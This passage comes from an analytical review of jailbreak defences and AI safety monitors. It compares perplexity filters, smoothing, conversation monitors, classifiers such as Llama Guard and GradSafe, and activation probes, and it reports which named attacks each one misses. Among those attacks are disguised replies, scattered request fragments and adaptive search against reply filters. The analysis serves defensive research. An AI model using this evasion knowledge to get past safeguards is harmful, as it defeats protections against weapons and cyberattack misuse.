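| Semantic Smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 5% | 11.5% |

Some of these changes can't be effects of the defences. Erase-and-Check can only block a prompt, and the perplexity detector never fired, so neither should have turned a refusal into a harmful answer. Yet DeepSeek-R1 went from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check, and Gemma 4 went from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter. Pratap and colleagues count these among the cases where a defence made a model less safe, but differences between runs or errors by the judge seem more likely causes.

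If runs can differ by 11 points for such reasons, the 14-point rise on Phi-4 with SmoothLLM is weak evidence for the paper's explanation that typos can stop a borderline model from refusing. The drop on Granite with Self-Denoised Smoothing, from 56% to 28%, is harder to dismiss. The paper suggests that hiding words sometimes removes enough of the role-play to help a weakly trained model. If so, the defence prevented some fluent jailbreaks, although it seemed to do the opposite on Phi-4.

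### Two defences that look for unusual scores

The perplexity detector raised no alarm in 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The records come from only 100 prompts, run on six models at five thresholds. If we treat this as no alarms on 100 prompts, the true catch rate for prompts of this kind could still be as high as 3%.

The detector was also only one variant, with ten-token windows. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered another 803 records (27%) whose perplexity scores had not crossed the threshold. So the combined filter was active despite the zero, and that rule may explain why fewer attacks succeeded on Phi-4. The audit didn't measure how often either rule would flag harmless prompts, so it's hard to tell whether the thresholds were strict or lenient. A stricter windowed filter might have caught a few of the stranger prompts, as Mura and colleagues' filter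 did with the output of PAIR and TAP.

The sixth defence was the conversation monitor that keeps a running total of suspicion. Pratap and colleagues tested it on 6,000 four-turn attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. The monitor flagged only 306 of the 2,526 attacks that succeeded, a conditional catch rate of 12.1%. It flagged 523 of the 3,474 failed attacks, or 15.1%, so it was slightly less likely to raise an alarm when an attack worked.

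Pratap and colleagues call the 15.1% a false-positive rate, but these conversations seem to have been failed attacks rather than ordinary chats, so an alarm on one of them may have been justified. An operator still couldn't rely on this monitor, because it missed nearly nine in ten of the attacks that did harm.

The monitor's developers had reported stopping 93% of attacks on their own benchmark, but Pratap and colleagues say the individual steps in those attacks were more suspicious. How the audit scored each turn may also matter. A keyword scorer, which misses paraphrased requests, handled half of the conversations, and a language model handled the other half. The 12.1% figure combines both halves, so the monitor may have done better with the language model as scorer.

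Splitting the attack over several turns also defeated models that had refused all the single-turn prompts. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers in 76% of these conversations, Qwen 3.6 in 35%, Gemma 4 in 21% and OLMo 3.1 in 5%.

### Different mechanisms with the same assumption

These six defences can miss the same attacks, even though they variously delete text, add typos, paraphrase, measure probability or keep a running score. All of them depend on the attack leaving some trace besides its overall meaning, such as a removable stretch of text, a wording that stops working when changed, or an unusual score on a prompt or a turn. Gibberish suffixes leave many such traces, but a well-written fluent jailbreak may leave none, so a switch to fluent attacks can defeat all six defences.

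Suppose six defences each miss 5% of gibberish attacks and 95% of fluent ones, and their misses are independent within each style. Almost no gibberish attacks get past all six, but 74% of fluent attacks do (0.95^6). On an even mixture of the two styles, each defence misses 50% of attacks. Someone who assumed the misses were independent across the mixture would expect 1.6% of attacks to get past all six (0.5^6), but the actual share is 37%. This is the case of positive covariance in Littlewood and Miller's theory.

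It therefore seems better to compare monitors by the properties an attack must have for them to catch it than by how they work. By that standard, a windowed perplexity filter and Erase-and-Check are similar, since both need the attack to contain a stretch of text that differs from the rest.

The audit reports a separate success rate for each defence, so it doesn't establish whether they missed the same prompts. On Granite, 28% of prompts succeeded against Self-Denoised Smoothing and 43% against Erase-and-Check. The smaller group could fall entirely within the larger one, or the two might not overlap at all. If they don't overlap, using both defences might stop all of these prompts. Pratap and colleagues have released their records, so others can check for overlap.

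The results also call for caution because the work is a preprint and nearly all the single-turn evidence comes from Phi-4 and Granite. The attackers didn't know about the defences or adapt to them. This makes the failures more worrying, since prompts that anyone could copy were enough, but a determined attacker would probably succeed against the defences more often than the attackers did here.

The audit's grouping of PAIR and AutoDAN with GCG as attacks that leave odd statistics is also open to dispute. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found that a windowed filter blocked all 100 prompts with a gibberish suffix and none of 100 prompts from a program in the style of AutoDAN. That program built its prompts from 30 ready-made fluent sentences, so it may have produced smoother text than the original AutoDAN, whose prompts some strict filters catch.

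The classification matters because Semantic Smoothing did well against PAIR and AutoDAN in its developers' tests. If those attacks do produce text with odd statistics, these results fit the audit's explanation. If PAIR's prompts are fluent, as seems more likely, then paraphrasing has stopped some fluent jailbreaks, and the argument that a faithful paraphrase must preserve them is too simple. Perhaps popular hand-written prompts survive paraphrasing better than the output of a program that stops as soon as one draft works.

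### Do language models make the same mistakes?

A monitor that judges meaning doesn't rely on a prompt having a removable suffix or an unusual perplexity score. But most such monitors are language models, like the policy model they guard, and the two might misread a prompt in the same way. Their pretraining data overlap, and developers may safety-train both on the same public collections of harmful requests. The two can also share a base model, meaning that both started as the same pretrained network and were then trained for different jobs.

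Language models' errors on ordinary questions overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

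Studies of language models as judges point the same way. These judges compare answers or label texts, so the work resembles a monitor's, although the items aren't attacks. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is roughly

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

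Choosing a judge from another company doesn't reliably reduce shared errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that model family affected how much errors overlapped on one dataset, but the ten judges still provided only as much evidence as 3.4 independent ones.

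A monitor that isn't a language model can share far fewer misses with one that is. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as commands that would delete a database. One check was a list of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models. Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Both missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of the language models both missed only 1.3%, close to the expected 1.4%.

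Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

The two language models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules plus one language model are equivalent to about 2. This is good evidence that using different mechanisms can make defences fail nearly independently on a fixed set of inputs.

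This result doesn't carry over to an attacker who chooses the inputs. The rules missed 53% of a group of actions they weren't designed for, and Yang warns that anyone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. A perplexity filter has the same problem with attackers who write fluently.

### Jailbreaks that transfer between models

Jailbreaks provide a more direct test. If prompts that fool one model usually fool another, a monitor built from the second may miss the prompts that fool the first.

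In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 adversarial prompts on 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They also compared how the models represent text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, and measured how much these groups overlapped between models. When two models were very similar by this measure, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it worked on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs.

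Their second experiment suggests that similar representations are one cause of jailbreaks transferring between models. They trained one model to imitate another's answers, using only harmless instructions. The two models' representations became more alike, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more effective against the model it had imitated. Similar safety data can't explain this change, because the imitator was never trained on the other model's replies to harmful requests.

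Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should add external safeguards such as separate classifiers. This is sensible, but their own result gives a reason to doubt that a classifier would catch what the policy model missed. If the classifier starts from a similar language model, it may represent a disguised request in a similar way and miss it too. But training it to detect harm may change those representations enough to avoid the problem. Angell and colleagues didn't include classifiers in their experiments, so they didn't test either possibility.

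Attacks often transfer better between models in the same family. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), an attack program trained against a small Qwen model succeeded 64% of the time on a much larger Qwen model, compared with 43% and 45% on two models from other families. Another version of the program succeeded 75% to 80% of the time on closed models from different families. In *JailBound* (2026), prompts optimized on a Qwen model succeeded only 21% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates depend on how well the target is defended as well as how similar it is to the original model, so the low rate on Claude may be due more to its safeguards than to its differences from Qwen.

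### Separating the possible causes

Comparisons between commercial models can't isolate the effect of a common base model, because models that share one usually share training data and a developer too. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated these factors by building 150 small models. They trained three base models separately on each of 25 pretraining datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same examples in a different order. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

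For every pair of models, the researchers correlated how often each prompt got past one model's refusals with how often it got past the other's. They also calculated what share of the prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on one model did so on the other.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that stay reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | 75% |
| Pretraining data, but not the base model | 0.81 | 61% |
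| Neither | 0.78 | 59% |

Sharing a base model made a much larger difference than sharing pretraining data. Retraining the same network on the same data in the same order gave a correlation of only 0.84 with the original, presumably because tiny numerical differences grew during training. So a monitor that starts from the same base model as the policy model probably runs the greatest risk of sharing its blind spots. A developer could reduce that risk by starting from a different training run, even one on identical data.

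This is still an extrapolation, because Chang and colleagues tested models that refuse requests, not monitors that classify them. Their largest models had a billion parameters, far fewer than current policy models. The judge also misclassified many refusals as compliance, but human labels for four of the models showed the same pattern.

The effect of shared safety data is less clear. When Chang and colleagues used a different public collection of safety examples, models with a common base still agreed more than models without one, by almost exactly the same margin. This shows that the effect of the base model doesn't depend on a particular collection. But both models in each pair learned from the same safety examples, so the test doesn't show what would happen if they learned from different ones. Shared safety data could account for part of the 0.78 that remains when models have neither a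 base model nor pretraining data in common.

### Are some attacks simply hard?

Much of that remaining agreement may come from differences between prompts rather than from the models' common origins. Some jailbreak templates are stronger than others and some requests are easier to refuse, so the same prompts will work on any two models to some extent, which is Eckhardt and Lee's point about difficult inputs.

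However, difficulty alone can't explain the effect of a common base model. Chang and colleagues estimated how strong each template and each request was for a given model, then subtracted both to leave the effect of the particular combination. On these prompts, the correlation between models with a common base was 0.21 higher than between other models trained on the same data before the subtraction, and 0.53 higher after it. Models with a common base therefore seem to share weaknesses to particular combinations as well as general weaknesses.

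Difficulty explains more of the overlap in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which attacked each of seven safeguards separately on Vicuna-7B, using the same 100 harmful requests. Excluding a trained safety classifier that blocked nearly everything, requests that succeeded against one safeguard tended to succeed against the others, with an average correlation of 0.59. But this was no higher than the agreement between repeated attacks on the undefended model. Controlling for how readily the undefended model answered each request removed 71% of the correlation, and by a second method, difficulty accounted for 83%. On Llama-2, which refused far more often, the first method removed only 34%.

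These percentages probably overstate how hard the attacks were for the safeguards. An attack succeeds only if the policy model also gives a harmful answer, and most of these safeguards hardly changed which attacks succeeded. On 800 shared prompts, for instance, the windowed filter and a probe on the model's early activations blocked nothing. The results for two such safeguards are correlated largely because both depend on the same policy model's answers.

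Yang had a similar problem with the checks on agents. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the correlation between language models, depending on how he measured it, and he concluded that his data couldn't settle the figure. One reason is probably that researchers have to measure difficulty using other systems. If every language model has the same blind spot, they will all fail on an input that exploits it, so the input will look hard. Human readers could help distinguish the two cases. If careful people recognise a prompt as harmful but language models don't, that is evidence of a common blind spot. If the prompt also fools the people, it is probably just hard.

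The answer affects how a developer should respond to missed attacks. A monitor with a different base model may catch prompts that exploit a weakness specific to the policy model. But if a prompt is ambiguous to any reader, another monitor that sees only the prompt will add little, and the monitor needs different information, such as the reply.

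## Which monitors catch what the policy model misses?

A monitor with different training or different information may catch an attack that fooled the policy model, but how often depends on the attack. Xin and colleagues tested six monitors against ten attacks on seven policy models. They took 417 harmful requests from five existing datasets and matched each with a harmless request on the same topic. GPT-4 judged the replies. Five of the policy models were open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. All seven are well behind current systems.

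### Six monitors and ten attacks

Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service sort text into categories of harm, and both can check prompts and replies. Xin and colleagues also asked o3, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, whether a text described harmful behaviour.

PromptGuard and InjecGuard are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks. They check for signs of attempts to manipulate a language model, whatever the topic. GradSafe uses gradients and can check only prompts. The study didn't include a perplexity filter.

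AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP and AdvPrompter produce mostly readable text. Adaptive comes from the same work as PRS, which puts a machine-made suffix in a readable template. The other attacks disguise the request in various ways:

- DrAttack splits it into harmless-looking parts.
- DeepInception puts it inside nested stories.
- ReNeLLM rewords it and places it inside another task.
- CodeChameleon scrambles it and presents it as a programming problem.
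- Crescendo works up to it over several turns.

The table shows the share of prompts each monitor flagged when the attacks targeted Llama-3.1-8B. The success column gives the attack success rate with no monitor in place. Crescendo is missing because Xin and colleagues ran it only on the GPT models.

| Prompts | Success | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | PromptGuard | InjecGuard | GradSafe | o3 |
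|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 28% | 75% | 95% | 99% | 17% | 97% | 98% |
| TAP | 31% | 65% | 71% | 99% | 22% | 78% | 96% |
| PAIR | 16% | 57% | 67% | 99% | 24% | 75% | 89% |
| DrAttack | 9% | 57% | 61% | 100% | 42% | 8% | 97% |
| DeepInception | 5% | 73% | 87% | 100% | 54% | 15% | 93% |
| AutoDAN | 6% | 54% | 61% | 100% | 57% | 8% | 96% |
| ReNeLLM | 56% | 42% | 89% | 100% | 92% | 3% | 91% |
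| Adaptive | 38% | 86% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CodeChameleon | 38% | 5% | 56% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Plain harmful requests | – | 77% | 96% | 100% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Matched harmless requests | – | 5% | 6% | 100% | 6% | 12% | 14% |

The AutoDAN row may contain a copying error. Its figures for Llama Guard, PromptGuard and GradSafe match DrAttack's, although GradSafe flagged 43% to 82% of AutoDAN prompts aimed at the other open models.

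### Opposite blind spots

On Llama-3.1-8B, InjecGuard flagged 17% of AdvPrompter's prompts and all of CodeChameleon's, while GradSafe flagged 97% of AdvPrompter's and none of CodeChameleon's. Across the five open models, InjecGuard flagged between 11% and 28% of AdvPrompter's prompts, and GradSafe flagged at least 91%. GradSafe flagged no CodeChameleon prompts on any of the seven models, and InjecGuard flagged all of them on six. The paper lists zero for InjecGuard on the seventh, Llama-2-7B, but it also lists a pass rate of zero there, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

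This is probably because the two monitors screen for different things. InjecGuard screens for manipulation rather than harm, and it flagged fewer than half of the plain harmful requests. AdvPrompter leaves the request in plain words and adds a natural continuation, so its prompts contain little that looks like an attack. CodeChameleon wraps requests in an unusual programming task with scrambled text, and a classifier that recognises this wrapper can catch every prompt without identifying the request inside.

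In this study, GradSafe paired each prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and computed Llama-2's gradients for the pair. It then measured how closely these gradients pointed in the same direction as those of known unsafe prompts, and flagged the prompt if the cosine similarity exceeded 0.25. This can work only if Llama-2 processes the prompt as a harmful request. AdvPrompter's requests are in plain words, so GradSafe catches them as often as it catches harmful requests with nothing added. Llama-2 probably processes a scrambled request as an ordinary coding task, to which "Sure" is a normal reply. Xin and colleagues similarly attribute GradSafe's failures to its need for a meaningful question and answer.

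InjecGuard therefore resembles a perplexity filter, which responds mostly to form, and GradSafe resembles refusal training, which responds mostly to meaning. At most 3% of AdvPrompter's prompts got past both, and none of CodeChameleon's did. But the pair does badly against DrAttack. InjecGuard flagged 42% of its prompts and GradSafe flagged 8%, so at least half got past both. When the target was Qwen2.5-7B, at least 62% got past both.

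DrAttack may succeed here because breaking up the request hides its meaning from GradSafe without leaving a wrapper that InjecGuard reliably recognises. Two monitors can thus each catch some attacks that the other misses, yet both miss another attack. Using both would also wrongly flag between 12% and 18% of the matched harmless requests, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

### Does at least one monitor catch nearly everything?

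Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak technique they tested. PromptGuard makes this true, but its detections are unhelpful because it also flagged every harmless request, even though they counted a prompt as flagged only if it scored at least 0.99.

One possible reason is that they counted a prompt as harmful if PromptGuard labeled it as either a jailbreak or an injected instruction. PromptGuard's developers recommend it especially for third-party content, such as a web page or an email. An instruction to the model is suspicious there, but a message from a user is supposed to contain instructions.

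Without PromptGuard, the conclusion depends mostly on o3, which flagged between 89% and 100% of each attack's prompts in the table. It also flagged 14% of the harmless requests. These were difficult cases, such as a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved, so the rate on everyday messages is probably much lower. Still, o3 took about seven seconds per exchange and cost $9,600 per million exchanges.

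Monitors that reason before they decide aren't always more accurate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons from a written policy to decide whether a text violates it. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than it, and its reasoning takes considerable time and computation.

A stricter test of the conclusion would use only monitors that raise few false alarms. OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and InjecGuard each flagged 5% or 6% of the harmless requests. The best of these three caught at least 92% of the prompts from AdvPrompter, ReNeLLM, Adaptive and CodeChameleon, but only 71% of TAP's, 67% of PAIR's and 61% of DrAttack's. So for some of the more fluent attacks, catching nearly everything with one filter requires either using o3 or accepting many more false alarms.

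A system that caught every attack detected by at least one monitor would also block many harmless requests. The best monitor differs between attacks, and a developer doesn't know in advance which attack is coming, so the system would have to let any monitor block a message. If the five monitors other than PromptGuard were used this way, together they would block between 14% and 43% of the matched harmless requests. These limits are approximate because a chart in the paper disagrees with its table of false-positive rates. The chart implies about 2% instead of 12% for GradSafe, and about 10% instead of 6% for Llama Guard.

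### The attacks that worked

These rates count all attempts, most of which failed. For example, only 16% of PAIR's attempts succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, so the 67% that Llama Guard flagged could include all of the successes or none of them. The conditional catch rate, which counts only attacks that succeeded against the policy model, would measure how many of those Llama Guard catches.

Xin and colleagues give enough detail to calculate it for four attacks on Mistral-7B, which complied with jailbreaks much more often. The table again covers monitors that read the prompt.

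| Attack | Success | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | InjecGuard | GradSafe | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 98% | 71% | 88% | 27% | 89% | 99% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 43% | 78% | 51% | 24–30% | 100% |
| Adaptive | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| ReNeLLM | 85% | 38% | 88% | 80% | 2% | 98% |

GradSafe's figure for DrAttack is a range because the paper's counts for that pair don't add up to the number of successful attacks reported elsewhere in the paper.

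Llama Guard and o3 therefore catch most of the attacks in this small sample that got past Mistral's refusal training. This is encouraging, because monitors could have missed the same attacks that get past the policy model. With DrAttack, two monitors flagged successful prompts more often than failed ones. Llama Guard flagged 78% of the prompts that worked and 42% of those that failed, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 43% and 9%.

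Splitting up a request may sometimes damage it so badly that neither the policy model nor the monitor can identify what the attacker wants. The attack then fails, but the prompt also looks harmless. If so, misses on failed attacks don't matter much, and the overall catch rate understates the monitor's performance.

Mistral-7B is an easy target, however, and attacks that fool a better-trained model may be harder to catch. Xin and colleagues infer that successful jailbreaks of the two Llama models are stealthier from the larger share of attempts that passed the filters. But their pass rates include attempts that the Llama models refused, and a refusal contains nothing harmful for a reply filter to flag. More refusals would therefore raise the pass rate even if the successful attacks were no stealthier. Testing the claim would require calculating conditional catch rates for the Llama models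 as well.

### Prompt monitors and reply monitors

For the same reason, overall catch rates understate how well reply monitors work on models that often refuse. Llama Guard flagged 71% of TAP's prompts to Llama-3.1-8B but only 20% of the replies. Only 31% of the attempts succeeded, so most replies presumably contained little to flag.

Attacks that almost always work give a fairer comparison. The table shows how Llama Guard did on four such attacks against Mistral-7B. The last column shows how many exchanges would get past both checks if their misses were independent.

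| Attack | Prompt flagged | Reply flagged | Neither flagged | Neither, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 67% | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| PAIR | 87% | 76% | 9% | 3% |
| TAP | 87% | 69% | 8% | 4% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |

Neither the prompt nor the reply is clearly better to monitor. Having Llama Guard check the reply as well as the prompt helped most with AutoDAN, where it reduced the share of missed attacks from 33% to 13%. But for the three attacks that got past Llama Guard, it missed both the prompt and the reply at least twice as often as it would have if the two checks' misses were independent. Harmless replies can't explain this for AutoDAN and TAP, because 98% of those attempts succeeded.

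A more likely explanation is that the same classifier made both decisions. If a request falls outside Llama Guard's list of harms, or near the edge of a category, the answer probably does too. The reply gives the classifier more information but doesn't correct errors in how it classifies harm. A reply monitor with different training might share fewer of the prompt monitor's misses.

Reply monitors are most useful when the prompt conceals the request. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 10% of CodeChameleon's prompts to GPT-4o, but 59% of the replies. Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the replies. The policy model has to unscramble the request before it can answer, and the harmful content then appears in plain words unless the attacker also gets the model to scramble its answer.

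On GPT-4o, Llama Guard flagged 95% of Crescendo's prompts but only 11% of the replies, although 43% of the attempts succeeded. The 95% is surprising because Crescendo is designed to begin innocently. All four monitors flagged its prompts about as often as they flagged the plain harmful requests: 76% and 77% for OpenAI's moderation service, 95% and 96% for Llama Guard, 46% and 47% for InjecGuard, and 97% for both with GradSafe. These close matches suggest that the monitors received something very like the original requests instead of the gradual conversation. Xin and colleagues conclude from the result that filters can detect multi-turn attacks through the final harmful reply, but the low catch rates on replies don't support this. That conclusion also conflicts with the multi-turn results of Pratap and colleagues, whose conversation monitor missed most successful attacks.

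Sharma and colleagues divide the work more deliberately between a prompt classifier and a reply classifier. The reply classifier is meant to stop many common jailbreaks, including GCG suffixes and prompts that contain a long series of invented conversations in which the model complies. It checks for the harmful answer, so it doesn't need to recognise the suffix. An attacker will therefore try to disguise the answer, and the prompt classifier is meant to catch instructions to do so.

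Prompt monitors have practical advantages. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic points out that a prompt classifier receives the same input as the policy model, so the two can share some of their computation. These savings matter because prompts make up most of the text that such systems process. A prompt monitor can also stop an attack before the policy model writes anything.

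An attacker can adapt to a reply monitor too. Xin and colleagues ran TAP against Mistral-7B with OpenAI's moderation service filtering replies. Ordinary TAP stops once the policy model complies, and only 28% of its attempts also got past the filter. When they changed TAP to keep revising its prompt until the reply also passed the filter, its success rate rose to 88%, compared with 98% without the filter.

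The filter seemed to prevent 69 harmful answers in every 100 attempts, but it prevented only about nine once the attacker took it into account. Xin and colleagues rightly emphasise that the attack took more work, but the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4, which is a very small obstacle for a program. OpenAI's service was one of the weaker monitors in their tests, so a better one might have held up longer.

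### Anthropic's combined classifiers

People are paid to try to break Anthropic's classifiers, which is a much harder test. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they aren't meant to catch most of the requests in Xin and colleagues' collection.

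Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get around the version with separate prompt and reply classifiers by disguising the reply. Attackers could also scatter pieces of a harmful request through otherwise harmless text, and the prompt classifier failed to put them together. Using both tricks at once defeated both classifiers, even though one read the prompt and the other read the reply.

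Disguises of this kind make the policy model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of difficult multiple-choice science questions correctly, but it got only 32% and 49% with two attacks that used both tricks. With four options per question, 32% is not much better than guessing. But the difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that does less damage.

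The table compares four versions of the system. Three of them use an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
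| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Activation probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The individual counts are too small to be strong evidence. At the older system's rate, the exchange classifier would be expected to have only about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, and two or fewer would occur roughly a fifth of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which all read the reply in context. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. Other things also changed, including the policy models and the language models behind the classifiers, so reading in context may not explain the whole improvement.

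About 1,700 hours of work and 198,000 attempts on the newest system produced no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Participants in the paid programme against the two classifiers in sequence also found none. But experts outside that programme did find such jailbreaks for the sequential system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty programme's failure to find an attack is therefore limited evidence that none exists.

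### How a cascade combines monitors

The two systems that use less compute are cascades. A first monitor, which uses little compute, checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second monitor that uses more. Unlike a system in which either monitor can block a message, a cascade misses every attack that the first monitor doesn't pass on, because the second monitor never receives it.

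The designers compensate by making the monitor that uses less computation very sensitive. In a month-long trial, the newest system ran in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for further checking, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of those the probe sent on. This sensitivity would be unacceptable if every alarm blocked a message, but a false alarm from the probe usually uses only a little extra computation.

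For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the two scores:

combined score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are logits, the natural logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. If the probe gives a 95% probability of harm and the classifier gives 40%, the logits are 2.9 and −0.4. The combined score is 1.4, or a probability of about 81%. A strong score from one monitor can therefore outweigh a weak score from the other. For monitors that miss different attacks, this works better than requiring both to flag an exchange, which would miss any attack that either monitor missed.

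### Do activation probes miss different attacks?

Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads the policy model's activations at every layer, while the text classifiers are separate language models. The researchers compared them on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get help with weapons. They set each monitor to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

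Alone, the probe did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as well as the larger one. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against it. Combining the probe with the larger classifier gave the best result, and a much bigger improvement than combining the two text classifiers. The probe and the larger classifier also agreed less about which exchanges looked most harmful than the two text classifiers did, as measured by the rank correlation between their scores.

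The improvement at a fixed refusal rate is better evidence than the low correlation because it directly measures how well the monitors complement each other. The monitors were trained on mostly the same examples, so differences in training data are unlikely to explain why the probe added more than a second text classifier did.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination using the same attacks on which they measured success, which inflates the combinations' results, although equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier. They also didn't break down the results by attack style, so readers can't tell which attacks the probe caught and the classifier missed. The probe also raised more alarms on harmless scientific questions.

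These results suggest that a probe often doesn't share the policy model's blind spots, even though it relies on that model's internal state. A policy model may represent a request as harmful and still comply, for example because a role-play instruction overrides its training to refuse. The probe can use that representation even when the model complies. It would be less useful if the attack prevented the model from representing the request as harmful.

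In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes for requests to help with cyberattacks. They got the best accuracy with little computation by pairing probes with prompted classifiers, which are language models that follow written instructions about what to flag. This fits Anthropic's finding about combining monitors, but the pairing is partly meant to save computation, so it is weaker evidence that the two monitors miss different attacks.

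Kramár and colleagues also found that existing probes generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones. Similarly, a suffix at the end of a long message can get past a whole-prompt perplexity filter because the rest of the message dilutes its effect on the score. New probe designs dealt with the length problem, but the probes also needed varied training data to work across other changes, such as conversations with several turns. These findings influenced the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

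### How current safeguards compare

Developers choose which results to publish about their own monitors, so independent tests are especially valuable. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, compared the safeguards of four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes 1,500 attacks that combined 67 techniques, collected mostly from public sources. A program chose 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced attacker designed the other 500.

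They tested these attacks on requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. To save money, they tried every attack on a few requests and ran only the promising ones on the full set of 360. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in one area. The last column of the table gives the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search with FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, gives the lower limit for the two strongest models.

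| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

These differences are far too large to be due to errors by the automated judges. In a check against human labels, the judges missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2% of the failures as successes. The expert's attacks were much more successful than the random ones, but they worked best on the same models and topics. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively instead of finding new ones.

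The results are harder to interpret as evidence about monitors because the tests measured whole systems, so they can't show whether refusal training, a prompt filter or a probe stopped a given attack. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing layers. Google had already used probes to limit misuse of Gemini when FAR.AI found these jailbreaks, which suggests that having a certain kind of monitor isn't enough. But it isn't clear whether those probes covered the version that FAR.AI tested.

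Blind spots can also depend on the topic. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas. The same style of prompt could therefore fail on one subject and succeed on another, which comparing monitors by attack style alone would not show.

All of the attacks were static, meaning none changed in response to the target's replies. The test therefore excludes GCG and the kind of persistent search that got TAP past OpenAI's moderation service. FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A model with no universal jailbreaks in this test has resisted a large collection of common tricks, but an adaptive attacker might still jailbreak it.

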